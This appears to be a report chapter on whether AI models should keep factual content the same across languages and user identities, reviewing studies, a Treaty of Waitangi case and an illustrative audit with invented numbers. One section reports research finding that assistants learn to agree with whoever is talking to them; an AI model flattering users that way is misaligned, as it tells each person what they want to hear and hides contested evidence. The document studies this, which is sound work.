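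When a recommendation is adapted, it matters whether the new advice adds to the old or replaces it. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a model given a description of a culture's norms kept its advice on sunscreen and added suggestions about clothing. In the diabetes example, the relative replaces the blood test, which is a loss. The claim about herbal tea is false, whoever is asking. Value judgements can change just as much. The models in *The Culture Within* (2026) called certain norms about gender roles outdated stereotypes, but accepted them when the question named a country.

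Hershcovich and colleagues divide the subject differently, into linguistic form and style, common ground (what people can assume others know), aboutness (what they care to talk about) and values. Form roughly matches the first layer in the table, and aboutness matches emphasis and omission. Their scheme has no separate category for factual claims, where the disagreement over adaptation is sharpest.

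### A formal definition of inconsistency

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, define one kind of change precisely. Let *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*) be the answer that a model *M* gives to user *u* who asks question *x* in language *l*. The model is inconsistent if there are two languages for which

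*M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₁) ≠ *M*(*u*, *x*, *l*₂)

where ≠ means that the answers differ in meaning and not just in wording. In their example, a user who has told the model he is British asks a question about literature. The model answers "Shakespeare" in English and "Cervantes" in Spanish. The user is the same man with the same question, so the language alone has changed the answer. Resck and colleagues found such inconsistency in all three models they tested.

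The definition would also cover a Māori nurse who asks about metformin in English and in te reo but learns about vitamin B12 only from the English answer. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language still counts as consistent. So does one that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language, which is why Resck and colleagues separately measure whether a model takes account of who the user is. Their main test also uses multiple-choice questions, so it cannot detect when a model leaves out a warning.

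The largest gap concerns two users who write in the same language. The definition holds *u* fixed, so it does not apply to the two women in the diabetes example, who both write in English. One could extend it by splitting the user into an audience *a*, such as "Māori", and circumstances *s* that affect which answer is right, such as where she lives, what medicines she takes and what she wants. If *C* stands for the substantive content of an answer, constancy of content then requires

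*C*(*M*(*a*₁, *s*, *x*, *l*₁)) = *C*(*M*(*a*₂, *s*, *x*, *l*₂))

for any two audiences and any two languages. Two women with the same illness, clinic and wishes should get the same content, while a woman in another country may need different advice.

Much of the dispute over adaptation is about what counts as a circumstance. If a user says she wants to decide with her family, a model should respect that wish whatever her ancestry. If she hasn't said this and the model assumes it because she is Māori, it has treated the audience she belongs to as a circumstance, even though the guess will sometimes be correct.

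Resck and colleagues call for consistent answers across languages only when a user has stated an identity. When the user has not, they think it is often appropriate to adapt the answer to the language of the question. They also warn that a developer could misuse consistency training to impose one culture's answers on every language.

### The case for constancy

The simplest argument for keeping the content the same is that people have an equal claim to the facts. If the warning about vitamin B12 matters to one patient, it matters to the other. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, review research that takes this view. Most multilingual medical tests are translations that keep the original correct answers, and researchers count any other answer as an error. The makers of one such test argue that incomplete health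 information can cost lives. Bui and colleagues also cite a study in which two models judged depression to be less severe when prompted in Chinese than in English, and it is hard to see how that difference could serve Chinese speakers.

Another argument is that adapting answers can hide steering, because a user sees only her own answer and cannot tell what the model would have told someone else. A developer could therefore push different groups towards different conclusions without saying anything false, by choosing what to put first and what to leave out. OpenAI has a rule that adapting an answer to a country's language, law and norms, known as localization, may not change its substance.

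The steering need not be deliberate. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that assistants learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. The answers then appear to represent many views across all users, although each user mostly hears her own. Their proposals include having a model mark a contested view as one of several ("scoping") and point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence ("signalling"). In the diabetes case, the model could write, "Many people like to involve their family in this; tell me if you would rather not." The user can then see the assumption and reject it. This addresses the complaint about secrecy, but the warning is still missing.

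### The case for adaptation

Some answers are right only in a particular setting. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, distinguish universal knowledge, such as the percentage of the human body that is water, from knowledge that varies with local norms or rules, such as the emergency number. They found that methods for making a model's answers agree across languages improved its universal knowledge but damaged its local knowledge. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests models on questions whose answers depend on location, including tax dates and mains voltage.

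Uniform standards can also penalise good advice. Bui and colleagues describe a study of a chatbot that gave women in India information on sexual and reproductive health. An American-made test marked down its dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States. It also rejected advice on breastfeeding for leaving out US federal law.

Supporters of adaptation add that supposedly neutral answers also reflect a particular culture. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that when questions named no culture, a third of the answers were closest to those typical of the United States. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found that models' default interpretations of expressions such as those for time and quantity were not culturally neutral. The ordinary answer about metformin assumes a patient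 who eats toast and decides alone, so keeping content constant could mean giving everyone an answer meant for that patient.

This is a good reason to choose the common content carefully, and perhaps to have people from many cultures choose it, but it does not show that the content should vary. The emergency number depends on where the caller is, not on her culture. A Korean speaker in Auckland has to dial 111, and a model that infers her location from her language will give her a number that works in Seoul. Han and colleagues' test rewards that inference, because the questions contain no other clue to location. Bui and colleagues note that a medical question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Emergency numbers, voltages and fish on sale belong among the circumstances *s*, so even a strict supporter of constancy can let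 them change the answer.

Adapting answers to culture itself has to be justified by what people value and want to know. Hershcovich and colleagues see a conflict they cannot resolve, because respecting a culture's values may mean repeating attitudes that harm some of its members. They recommend working with people from the culture, who can best judge which of its attitudes an outsider may challenge.

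### A survey of 348 professionals

Bui and colleagues asked 170 medical professionals, 121 people in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) and 57 anthropologists in Germany, Spain and the United States whether the language of a medical question should influence the answer. Respondents chose between two opinions. One was that it should not, and that the answer should rest only on current science. The other was that language is part of a cultural identity with its own ideas of illness and healing, so the answer should follow that culture's medical practices.

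| Profession | Germany | Spain | United States | Average share choosing the same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 60 | 57 | 53 | 53.7% |
| NLP | 53 | 21 | 47 | 61.2% |
| Anthropology | 17 | 20 | 20 | 19.2% |

At least three quarters of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation, while medical professionals and NLP researchers were divided. In Germany, 65 percent of medical professionals wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 53 percent in Spain and 43 percent in the United States. Of the six medical and NLP groups, only the German medical one differed from an even split by more than chance could easily explain. Bui and colleagues also had 11 AI models answer as if they belonged to these professions. The models chose the same answer in every language about 80 percent of the time when answering as NLP researchers and 84 percent as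 medical professionals, so they were a poor substitute for asking people.

The results are hard to interpret because a doctor could agree with part of each option. One example is a doctor who would explain metformin differently to different patients but give them all the same warnings. Another is a doctor who thinks that current science supports different screening rules in different countries. The second option also ties the answer to the culture of the language, which doesn't help the Korean speaker in Auckland. Respondents noticed these problems. The most common theme, in 13 of 44 relevant comments, was that the content should stay the same while the communication adapts. Eight comments said that language and culture are different things.

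The sample was also limited. It came from professional networks and a paid survey website in three Western countries, and included few anthropologists. Bui and colleagues collected no personal details beyond education and profession, so it is not known whether any respondent was Indigenous. They did not survey patients as such, and they found no study testing whether consistent or adapted answers serve patients better.

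### Medicines, screening and traditional remedies

Metformin works the same way in every country, so an explanation of how it works doesn't need to change with the audience. Screening guidelines differ between countries, even though they are based on the same international research. For osteoporosis, the American guideline combines a bone scan with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty more. Bui and colleagues attribute such differences partly to social and economic conditions and to preference. They also cite a study in which ChatGPT could not reliably give the bowel cancer screening advice that applied in a given country.

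Suppose one country invites people to bowel cancer screening from the age of 50 and another from 60. A model should tell each user the local age, since that decides when the invitation arrives. Its answers can still be consistent, because "screening starts at 50 in the first country and at 60 in the second" is true for both users. Leaving out the other country's rule makes the answer shorter, but a 55-year-old man in the second country with a family history of the disease might want to know that he would already qualify in the first. He could then ask his doctor about an earlier test or press his government to change the rule.

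Traditional medicine is a harder case. On a test called Africa Health Check, described by Bui and colleagues, models defaulted to Western treatments even where local health systems would prescribe something else. Roughly 80 percent of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care, according to the test's creators. A model that never mentions these remedies fails the people who use them, if only because herbs can interact with prescribed drugs. This is also true in Europe, where St John's wort, a popular herbal remedy in Germany, can make contraceptive pills less effective for women of any culture.

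An answer about a remedy may state that healers use it, that a patient can get it nearby, or that it works. The first two claims depend on custom and place, but whether a plant lowers blood sugar does not depend on who is asking. If a trial shows that it doesn't, a model should tell a Māori user as plainly as it would tell anyone else. But often nobody has paid for a trial, and then "no evidence that it works" is misleading. "Nobody has tested this properly" is more accurate, and it is the same for every audience. If healers restrict knowledge of how to prepare the remedy, a model can warn of known dangers and refer the user to a healer without giving the recipe.

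### A people's origin account and archaeology

Suppose a people teaches that its first ancestors came out of a lake in its territory, and archaeologists date the oldest settlement there to 6,000 years ago. A developer trying to please everyone might have a model give only the origin teaching to members and only the archaeological date to outsiders, but this would serve both groups badly. Members would miss research about their own land, and outsiders wouldn't learn what the people says about itself.

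Sometimes a date and a people's own account of their history conflict less than they seem to. *Decolonizing technosignatures (2026)*, a paper on the search for life beyond Earth, states that Indigenous peoples in what is now Canada and the United States have lived in their territories "since time immemorial", which it explains as thousands of years, so a date of 6,000 years does not contradict it. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation (2026)*, on the same subject, adds that for many Indigenous peoples knowledge depends on relationships and experience, which can mean holding several truths even when they conflict. Someone from one of these peoples may therefore accept both the date and their people's account.

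A model cannot settle a disagreement between a people's own account and an archaeological one by saying that both are true, since some members of the people and some archaeologists would deny it. It can attribute each account and state what it rests on, such as teachings passed down in certain families or the dating of charcoal from a hearth. A model that writes "the people believe" and then "archaeologists know" has judged between the accounts before showing the reader any evidence. If it avoids this, it can give everyone the same content, provided that the people has made its account public. The order may reasonably depend on the question, because a pupil who asks what her elders teach is asking something different from a student who asks about carbon dating.

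### Who sets the standard of truth

Zahra, Sk. and Chung argue in *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) that standard tests of AI already favour one kind of account. They audited all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge that OpenAI released in 2024. Each question must have "a single, indisputable answer". Of the 128 questions about Colombia, 117 ask when a municipality was founded. A single contributor wrote those 117, which make up about one in every 37 questions on the test.

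One question asks what year the municipality of Sonsón was founded. An official record gives a date, so a program can mark the answer right or wrong. People lived in the region before any Spanish official recorded a town, but their histories don't fit the question. Zahra and colleagues object that such questions treat a colonial record as the beginning of a community. Encyclopaedias were the main source for 73 percent of all the questions, and community or social sources for under 0.1 percent.

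The audit's scores are less convincing than these counts. Zahra and colleagues rated each question from 0 to 2 on six possible faults, such as excluding oral knowledge. They conclude that every question requires English-language archives, yet they gave every question a 1 on that point, which their scale defines as "primarily English; alternatives exist". The average total was only 1.78 out of 12. Two raters also checked 52 questions. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 on whether a question assumes a single truth, but below 0 on two of the other faults, even after they discussed their differences. These problems don't affect the finding about Colombia, which depends only on counting the questions.

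Some facts do not vary with culture, such as the percentage of water in the body or the year in which officials registered Sonsón. Someone who thinks that year unimportant, or resents what it stands for, can still agree that it is correct. A defender of SimpleQA can therefore rightly say that a model should give the year when asked when officials registered Sonsón, but this does not justify giving the same year when a user asks how old the community is. Culture affected which question the test's authors asked and which evidence they accepted, and a developer who tunes a model to score well on the test will pass those choices on to all the model's users.

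### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

The Treaty of Waitangi has an English text and a Māori text, and they differ on what Māori gave up. The table follows the comparison in the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*. The Tribunal inquires into Māori claims under the Treaty, and the law requires it to decide issues raised by the differences between the two texts.

| Subject | English text | Māori text |
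|---|---|---|
| Government (article 1) | Māori cede sovereignty | Māori give the Crown *kawanatanga*, the right of governance |
| Land and property (article 2) | Māori keep undisturbed possession of their lands, forests and fisheries | The tribes keep *rangatiratanga*, the authority they had always had over their lands and taonga |
| Land sales (article 2) | Only the Crown may buy land from Māori | The chiefs agree to sell land to the Queen at agreed prices |
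| Citizenship (article 3) | Māori receive royal protection and full citizenship | Māori receive the same rights and duties as the people of England |

More than 500 Māori signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, but only 39 signed a sheet with the English text. "Sovereignty" had no direct equivalent in Māori society, so the translators used *kawanatanga*, an existing transliteration of "governance". Māori knew the word from the New Testament, where it described figures such as Pontius Pilate, and they called the governor of New South Wales "Kawana". According to notes to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text*, nothing in the signatories' experience could have led them to understand *kawanatanga* as sovereignty.

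The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) concluded that the chiefs at the first signings, in the Bay of Islands and Hokianga, did not cede sovereignty to Britain. Britain had meant to acquire it but did not explain this to the chiefs, who agreed to a governor with power over British subjects and expected to remain his equals. The Tribunal did not address how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. According to the NZ Herald, the finding reversed statements in the Tribunal's earlier reports. Te Ao Māori News (2025) reported a further volume, which found that the Crown had systematically denied northern Māori the authority the Treaty guaranteed. The subject remains contentious, and in July 2026 the Tribunal urged the government to pause its reform of Treaty provisions in legislation (Tukaki, 2026, *Waitangi Tribunal Calls for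 Immediate Halt to Treaty Clause Reforms*).

Suppose a user asks a chatbot in English what Māori gave up, and it answers "sovereignty". She asks again in te reo, and it answers "*kawanatanga*". Each answer accurately reports one text, but the two are inconsistent under Resck and colleagues' definition. An automatic check would miss this if it translated *kawanatanga* as "sovereignty" before comparing the answers, because the translation would remove the difference in dispute. The definition also assumes that one can ask the same question in both languages. To ask in te reo whether Māori ceded sovereignty, a user has to choose a word for "sovereignty", as the translators did in 1840.

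The Treaty of Waitangi supports keeping an answer's content the same for every audience, even though the Treaty has a text in each language. A reader of either language needs to know that there are two texts, how they differ, who signed which, and what the Tribunal has found and left open. A short answer can cover this in three or four sentences. According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, the chiefs heard about the Treaty's possible benefits and about protection through a personal bond with Queen Victoria, but little about the restrictions they would face. A model that gave English speakers one text and Māori speakers the other would leave the two groups with different ideas of the same agreement, as the explanations did in 1840.

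## Do current models keep content the same across audiences?

Researchers can test whether a model gives different people different content by asking it the same question many times while varying the cues it gets about the user. Some of the differences they have found are drift, meaning nobody asked for them, while others followed an instruction to adapt.

Drift can be useful even though nobody requested it. If a user mentions her bach, the New Zealand word for a holiday home, it helps her if the model gives prices in New Zealand dollars. Requested adaptations can also do harm. For example, a clinic might tell its chatbot to be gentler with older patients, wanting only a change of tone, and the chatbot might stop mentioning side effects.

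### Clues in an earlier conversation

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and 21 chatbots, from a dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region. They added one question to the end of each conversation, worded identically for everyone. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. A typical question was whether someone with a two-day headache should see a doctor. The model had to answer yes or no, or give a single figure for a salary.

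The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, two models that anyone can download. For each yes-or-no question they measured the probability that the model would say yes. They then checked whether it differed between, say, Black and white users by more than chance would easily explain (p < 0.05). The sensitivity score is the share of questions for which it did:

sensitivity = questions with a significant difference / all questions in the field

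If the answers to 51 of the 102 medical questions differ significantly between women and men, the score for gender in medicine is 50 percent. In some fields the scores were above 50 percent for Black users compared with white users and for women compared with men. Some scores for age, religion and region were also 50 percent or more.

The changes varied in direction. For the same symptom, both models tended to send Black, Asian and Hispanic users to a doctor more readily than white users. They tended to send older users less readily than younger ones, which is the opposite of what a cautious doctor would do. Both were less likely to tell women that they qualified for a benefit, although the question gave the same facts for everyone. They also suggested lower salaries to non-white applicants, but the largest average gap was just over $400.

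Some of the measured sensitivity is due to chance. At a threshold of 0.05, about one question in twenty would count as sensitive even if the user's identity had no effect on the answers, which is probably about five of the 102 medical questions. This matters for the scores of 10 to 20 percent that Kearney and colleagues report for non-binary users, but it cannot explain a score of 50 percent. A statistically significant difference can also be very small. With thousands of conversations per question, the test can detect a change in the probability of "yes" from 50 to 52 percent, which no user would notice. Most of the shifts for gender and ethnicity were roughly that small when averaged over a whole field, though opposite shifts on different questions can cancel out in the average.

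The choice of questions also raised the scores. For medicine and law, the researchers started with a larger set and kept the versions each model was most uncertain about. An uncertain model changes its answer easily, so one that does so on half of these questions won't necessarily do so on half of all medical questions. The same model might tell everyone with crushing chest pain to go to hospital. Some of the political questions are also open to dispute, such as whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings, and a careful person would not answer them with one word.

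The title's claim about "the way you talk" is harder to support. The conversations differ in subject as well as style, and some users say who they are. The dataset's organisers had asked many users to discuss their values or something controversial. If older users talked more about religion, the model may have responded to that subject rather than to signs of age. Kearney and colleagues controlled for conversation type and chatbot, but not for subject. The cause matters little for the user with the headache, because neither her vocabulary nor an earlier chat about church should affect the advice on whether she needs a doctor.

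Yes-or-no answers also cannot show which facts a model selects when it can choose. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics. They made each request 100 times, each time with a description of a different fictional American. Software scored the similarity of the answers, with a maximum of 1. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.91, and xAI's Grok-4 was the most consistent. As a control, the researchers repeated each request 100 times with the same description, because a model seldom picks the same five facts twice even for one person.

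A score of this kind is only a rough guide to content. "The vaccine is safe" and "the vaccine is unsafe" can score as very similar because they share a subject and most of their words. The score also doesn't distinguish a user who received five different but equally useful facts from one who missed the fact she needed. *Who's Asking?* (2025) proposes a clearer standard in which a model may adapt its phrasing to the user but should keep the facts the same. Several of the professionals Bui and colleagues surveyed took a similar view.

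### The same question in another language

For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no cultural clues. They translated the requests from English into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, then collected ten answers to each request in each of the six languages from each of five small and medium-sized models. Another model scored the 6,000 answers out of 5. Every model's answers scored highest in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

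To check whether the judge was harsher on Hindi, the researchers translated some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so Hindi speakers were getting poorer advice.

Jain and Chopra then translated all the answers into English and had the judge label each one with the culture it reflected, from a list of six. It usually picked the culture associated with the original language. This is weaker evidence, because the judge had to choose one of the six, and a single mention of rupees could make an answer "Indian" even if the advice was the same as in English. No human checked the labels either. Human raters would have been worth paying for, because Ochieng and colleagues found that AI judges rated stories about Xichangana life far too generously.

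A further test used more than 750 factual questions about 29 regions. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, varied significantly with the language of the question. Because any change to a prompt can affect what a model writes, the researchers also added strings of random characters to the questions. The strings lowered accuracy, but the choice of string made no significant difference. Altering the prompt therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of language.

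Models can even be least accurate about a people's culture when asked in that people's own language. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about the Igbo of Nigeria, and every model did worse in Igbo than in English. One scored 99.5 percent in English and about 25 points lower in Igbo. This gap is a failure rather than cultural adaptation, because the models could give correct answers in English that they didn't give in Igbo, the language Igbo speakers are most likely to ask in.

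In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions that named no place, such as "What values shape family life?" They translated the questions into 24 languages and told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly. Depending on the model, between 43 and 78 percent of the answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share was 31 percent for English and 83 percent for Assamese, a language of north-eastern India. Among the remaining answers, the most common country was Japan for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for one model. *CulTrace* (2025) likewise found that when answering questions about other cultures, a small Llama model repeatedly referred to Japan and a small Gemma model to the United States.

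Fernandez de Landa and colleagues first saw clear signs of this preference after developers had trained a model on example answers, not in the earlier stage, when it learns from general text. If that holds widely, developers could change the preference by choosing different examples, which is much cheaper than collecting a new body of text. But none of the answers was wrong, because the prompt required a choice. The researchers also counted mainly by country, so a Spanish answer about families in Mexico City and one about families in a Maya village would both count as Mexico.

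*Location Not Found* asked its annotators for questions whose answers depend on the language of the question, so a model scores better if it treats language as a clue to place. A question in te reo Māori probably comes from New Zealand, but the language does not show which iwi (tribe) the user belongs to, and a model that guessed could attribute another iwi's customs to them.

### Training and steering for consistency

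Resck and colleagues, whose formal definition of inconsistency compares a user's answers across languages, also measured the problem and tried to train it away. They put 391 multiple-choice questions about everyday life to three models in eight languages. Their measure starts with the share of pairs of languages that agree (*P*ₒ) and corrects it for the agreement that chance would produce (*P*ₑ):

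κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

If a model gives one answer in four languages and a different answer in the other four, 12 of the 28 language pairs agree, so *P*ₒ is 0.43. If the agreement expected by chance is 0.25, κ is 0.24. A model scores 1 if it answers each question the same way in every language, provided it doesn't pick the same option for every question. An unusable answer counts as disagreeing with all the others, so a model cannot improve its score by writing nonsense.

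The remedy trains the model on its own majority answers:

1. The researchers ask the model a question that names no country, in all eight languages.
2. They take the answer that the most languages gave, provided that at least two gave it and there is no tie.
3. They train the model to prefer this answer to another one in every language.

| Model | Agreement (κ), before and after | Answers that fit the user's stated nationality | Correct answers about the countries in the training data |
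|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.31, then 0.41 | 42.4%, then 43.2% | 62.7%, then 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41, then 0.48 | 49.9%, then 43.1% | 69.8%, then 62.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.58, then 0.66 | 58.4%, then 55.9% | 72.7%, then 71.1% |

Agreement (κ) rose in all three models but stayed well short of 1. The training also made Llama less knowledgeable and less responsive to who the user was, though a gentler version recovered most of the loss. Telling the model the user's nationality, which is the usual advice, helped less, raising κ by only 0.02 to 0.04 on average. Inside the models, answers typical of the language's home country became much more common in the later stages of processing, at about the point where the model settled on an answer.

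This kind of consistency training pushes a model towards the answer it gives in most languages, which is risky for small languages. Suppose a developer added te reo as a ninth language and asked what visitors usually bring to a bereaved family. If the model answered "flowers" in most of the other languages and "koha", a gift that is often money, in te reo, the training would teach it to say "flowers" in te reo as well. Resck and colleagues would limit such training to cases where the user has stated an identity, and they advise checking which countries the answers favour before releasing the model.

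*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) uses "consistency" in another sense. It aimed to make a model answer questions asked in English as it would answer them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions, such as the nationality of a public figure with two passports, had more than one correct answer. In a first test of four models in six languages, answers differed most on people's occupations and cities of origin, and least on capital cities.

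Manev compared three methods on one of these models, Gemma 3 12B. The first was a plain instruction to take the perspective of someone from the other culture, the second added a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers while it wrote, and the third trained a small add-on. The instruction worked best overall. It shifted answers on disputed facts towards the other language's answers and hardly changed answers on ordinary facts. In one test, the added pattern worsened the answers on 234 ordinary subjects and improved them on only 58.

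The instruction also had a much wider effect than the facts required. Manev wrote 50 everyday scenarios for each culture, all in English, with one option typical of that culture and one typical of the English-speaking world. The model chose the option typical of the culture 33 percent of the time without the instruction and 86 percent with it. An operator who wanted only to correct a few nationalities would also have changed the model's advice on daily life. A simpler remedy for the person with two passports is to name both nationalities, which is correct in English, German and Bulgarian and needs no steering.

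### When someone asks for the adaptation

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a Japanese manager, using three prompts. The first asked only for a translation. The second also said who was writing to whom and asked for a polite, natural tone. The third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette, including that junior staff apologise more often when they impose on a superior. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated how appropriate the tone was from 1 to 7, and the averages were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83 respectively. The second and third prompts both scored significantly higher than the first, but the difference between those two could be due to chance.

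The longer prompts mostly changed the manner of the emails. The model used family names where the Americans had used first names, and it dropped phrases that thanked the manager in advance for agreeing. With the longest prompt, it also changed the content of one email, in which an employee asks for two more days to finish a report because a dashboard that a colleague looks after is out of date. The translation added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". The employee had apologised for any inconvenience but had not said this, and if she could not read Japanese, she would not know that the translation had her taking the blame.

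The raters could not have known either, because they saw only the Japanese. Their scores show that the emails sounded right and, to some extent, that readers felt inclined to agree to the requests. They do not show whether the content stayed the same. The phrase does little harm in an email about a report, but if a hospital used the same prompt for a letter about a delayed scan, the letter might admit to negligence that never occurred.

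Literal translation can also change the content. In an example from Tenzer and colleagues, a Japanese employee is asked whether a report will be ready by five and replies, "It is possible." The reply may signal doubt, but an American would probably hear a yes. Counting polite phrases would not reveal this misunderstanding or the added admission of fault.

In other studies, researchers tell a model which culture to represent and compare its answers with survey results. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, a standard questionnaire on cultural values. When the prompt named no culture, most models' answers were closest to those of the United States. When told to represent a particular country, seven of the eight moved closer to that country's results, though they had trouble with Japan and China. This shows that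 the instruction has some effect on questionnaire answers, but not that the model would give a person from that country better advice.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with a survey of 90 societies. The models underestimated how much the societies differ, with all three wordings the researchers tried. GPT-5 also exaggerated how much students differ from other people. In the survey, students' average answers nearly matched everyone's, with a correlation of 0.98. GPT-5's estimates for students had a correlation of only 0.73 with its general estimates, so naming this audience changed its answers more than the survey results warranted.

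### Tests with Indigenous audiences

*LIBRA* (Pang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 167,712 cases built from 367,384 New Zealand news articles and broadcast transcripts. Each case has three versions of a sentence. One version fits a stereotype, one replaces the group with another so that the stereotype no longer fits, and one contains an unrelated word. The test measures how much probability a model gives to each version. About 11 percent of the cases concern race or ethnicity, and nearly three quarters concern age.

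They also tested the models on local words that English dictionaries leave out, many of which come from te reo. *Karani*, for instance, is a Māori form of "granny". Asked to continue a sentence beginning "My karani", Llama 3 wrote about a 3D-printed model or a car, and GPT-2 wrote about iced coffee. Llama 3 scored 7.3 out of 100 on these words, and GPT-2 scored between 1 and 2. Models from the BERT family, an older design that fills in missing words, scored no more than about 4.

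*LIBRA* measures which sentences about a group a model rates as likely and whether it interprets New Zealand words correctly. It does not compare the answers a model gives Māori users with those it gives anyone else, so it does not test whether content stays the same across audiences. A model that shows no stereotypes about Māori might still leave a warning out of its answer to a Māori patient, and one that interprets the word *karani* correctly might still give condescending answers to everyone who uses it.

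A search found no experiments that compare a model's answers to Māori, Aboriginal, First Nations or Native American users with its answers to other people, though some may exist. The other studies do not provide this comparison either. Kearney and colleagues sort users as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic, mixed or other, so their results do not separate out any Indigenous users. The study by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues covers 24 languages, including Basque and Sundanese, but none native to the Americas, Australia or New Zealand.

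Adding an Indigenous group to an existing test would not be enough. In one of the benefits questions that Kearney and colleagues used, a low-income member of an American Indian tribe asks about a federal assistance programme. Tribal membership should affect the answer because it affects eligibility. A test that treated every difference between Native users and others as bias would mark the correct answer wrong. An adapted test would need to separate legal status, such as tribal citizenship, from a mere mention of ancestry, and include questions about restricted knowledge, where the right answer to most users may be a referral.

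Newer models have overtaken all the ones that produced these results. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) are now only of historical interest. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and GPT-4.5, Qwen3, Grok-4 and GPT-5 in 2025. Some of the older models still run inside products because anyone can download them, so their faults may still affect people. The results suggest what to check in the leading models of late 2026. The largest of the three models that Resck and colleagues tested was the most consistent, but the three came from different developers, so size may not be the reason. Newer chatbots may also draw on a user's earlier conversations, which gives them more clues about who is asking.

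### A small audit

A community organisation can run its own check on a current model without access to the weights. Suppose it wants to know whether a chatbot gives Māori tenants the same help as others when they ask, "The agency has stopped my rent support. What can I do?" The numbers below are invented.

1. The auditor asks the question without saying who she is and divides the answer into 20 separate claims. An experienced housing adviser confirms that they are correct and marks the essential ones, such as the deadline for an appeal.
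2. She asks again ten times in new conversations, still without saying who she is. She then asks ten times as a user who mentions being of English descent, and ten times as one who mentions being Māori. The town, income and type of tenancy stay the same.
3. She removes greetings and gives the answers to two people who do not know which user asked. They count how many of the 20 claims each answer keeps, drops or alters, and how many new claims it adds.
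4. She averages the counts and subtracts the changes that occurred when the same user asked again:

   net change = (dropped + altered + added) for the audience − (dropped + altered + added) for the repeat

| Who asks | Kept | Dropped | Altered | Added | Total changes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same user again | 17 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| User of English descent | 16 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
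| Māori user | 13 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Without the repeats, the auditor would have blamed the chatbot for all 12 changes to the Māori user's answer, although five of them would be expected from asking the same question twice. The audit includes a user of English descent because any personal detail might change the answer. His net change of 1 suggests that this effect is small. The auditor should also compare the Māori user's ten answers with one another. If they differ by about 12 changes, the model may just be answering her inconsistently, which is a different fault from consistently telling her something else.

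The net change of 7 consists of two more dropped claims, two more altered ones and three more added. The auditor has to read these claims to find out whether the changes matter. Suppose the additions are a free Māori legal service, the right to bring a relative to the hearing, and a suggestion to talk to an elder before appealing. The legal service is useful to this user. Every tenant has the right to bring a relative, so the ordinary answer should have included it too. The suggestion about the elder assumes something about her family that she did not say, and following it could delay her appeal.

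If one of the dropped claims is the appeal deadline, that omission outweighs all three additions, because a tenant who misses the deadline may lose her home. The adviser therefore marks the essential claims before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer could call the answer generous because the Māori user received more claims than anyone else (21, counting altered ones).

The auditor can repeat the test with a user who asks the chatbot to explain her options "in a way that fits how Māori families decide things". The auditor can then expect more additions, and the suggestion about the elder may be just what the user wanted. A missing deadline is still a failure, since nothing in her request justified leaving it out.

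One question is weak evidence about a model as a whole, so a proper audit would use many questions and report both the average counts and how much they varied. It should also record where each essential claim appears in the answer, because the counts don't reflect order.

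## Who decides how a model adapts to a culture

The developer, the organization that commissions a service, the user, and the people whose culture is invoked all have some claim to decide how a model adapts to that culture. For example, an auditor might find that a housing chatbot tells Māori tenants to talk to an elder before they appeal, and have to decide where to send her complaint. The developer trained the model, a ministry may have commissioned the service, and the tenant can change what she tells the chatbot. The advice also invokes Māori culture, though Māori people probably had no part in it.

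### Four claims to authority

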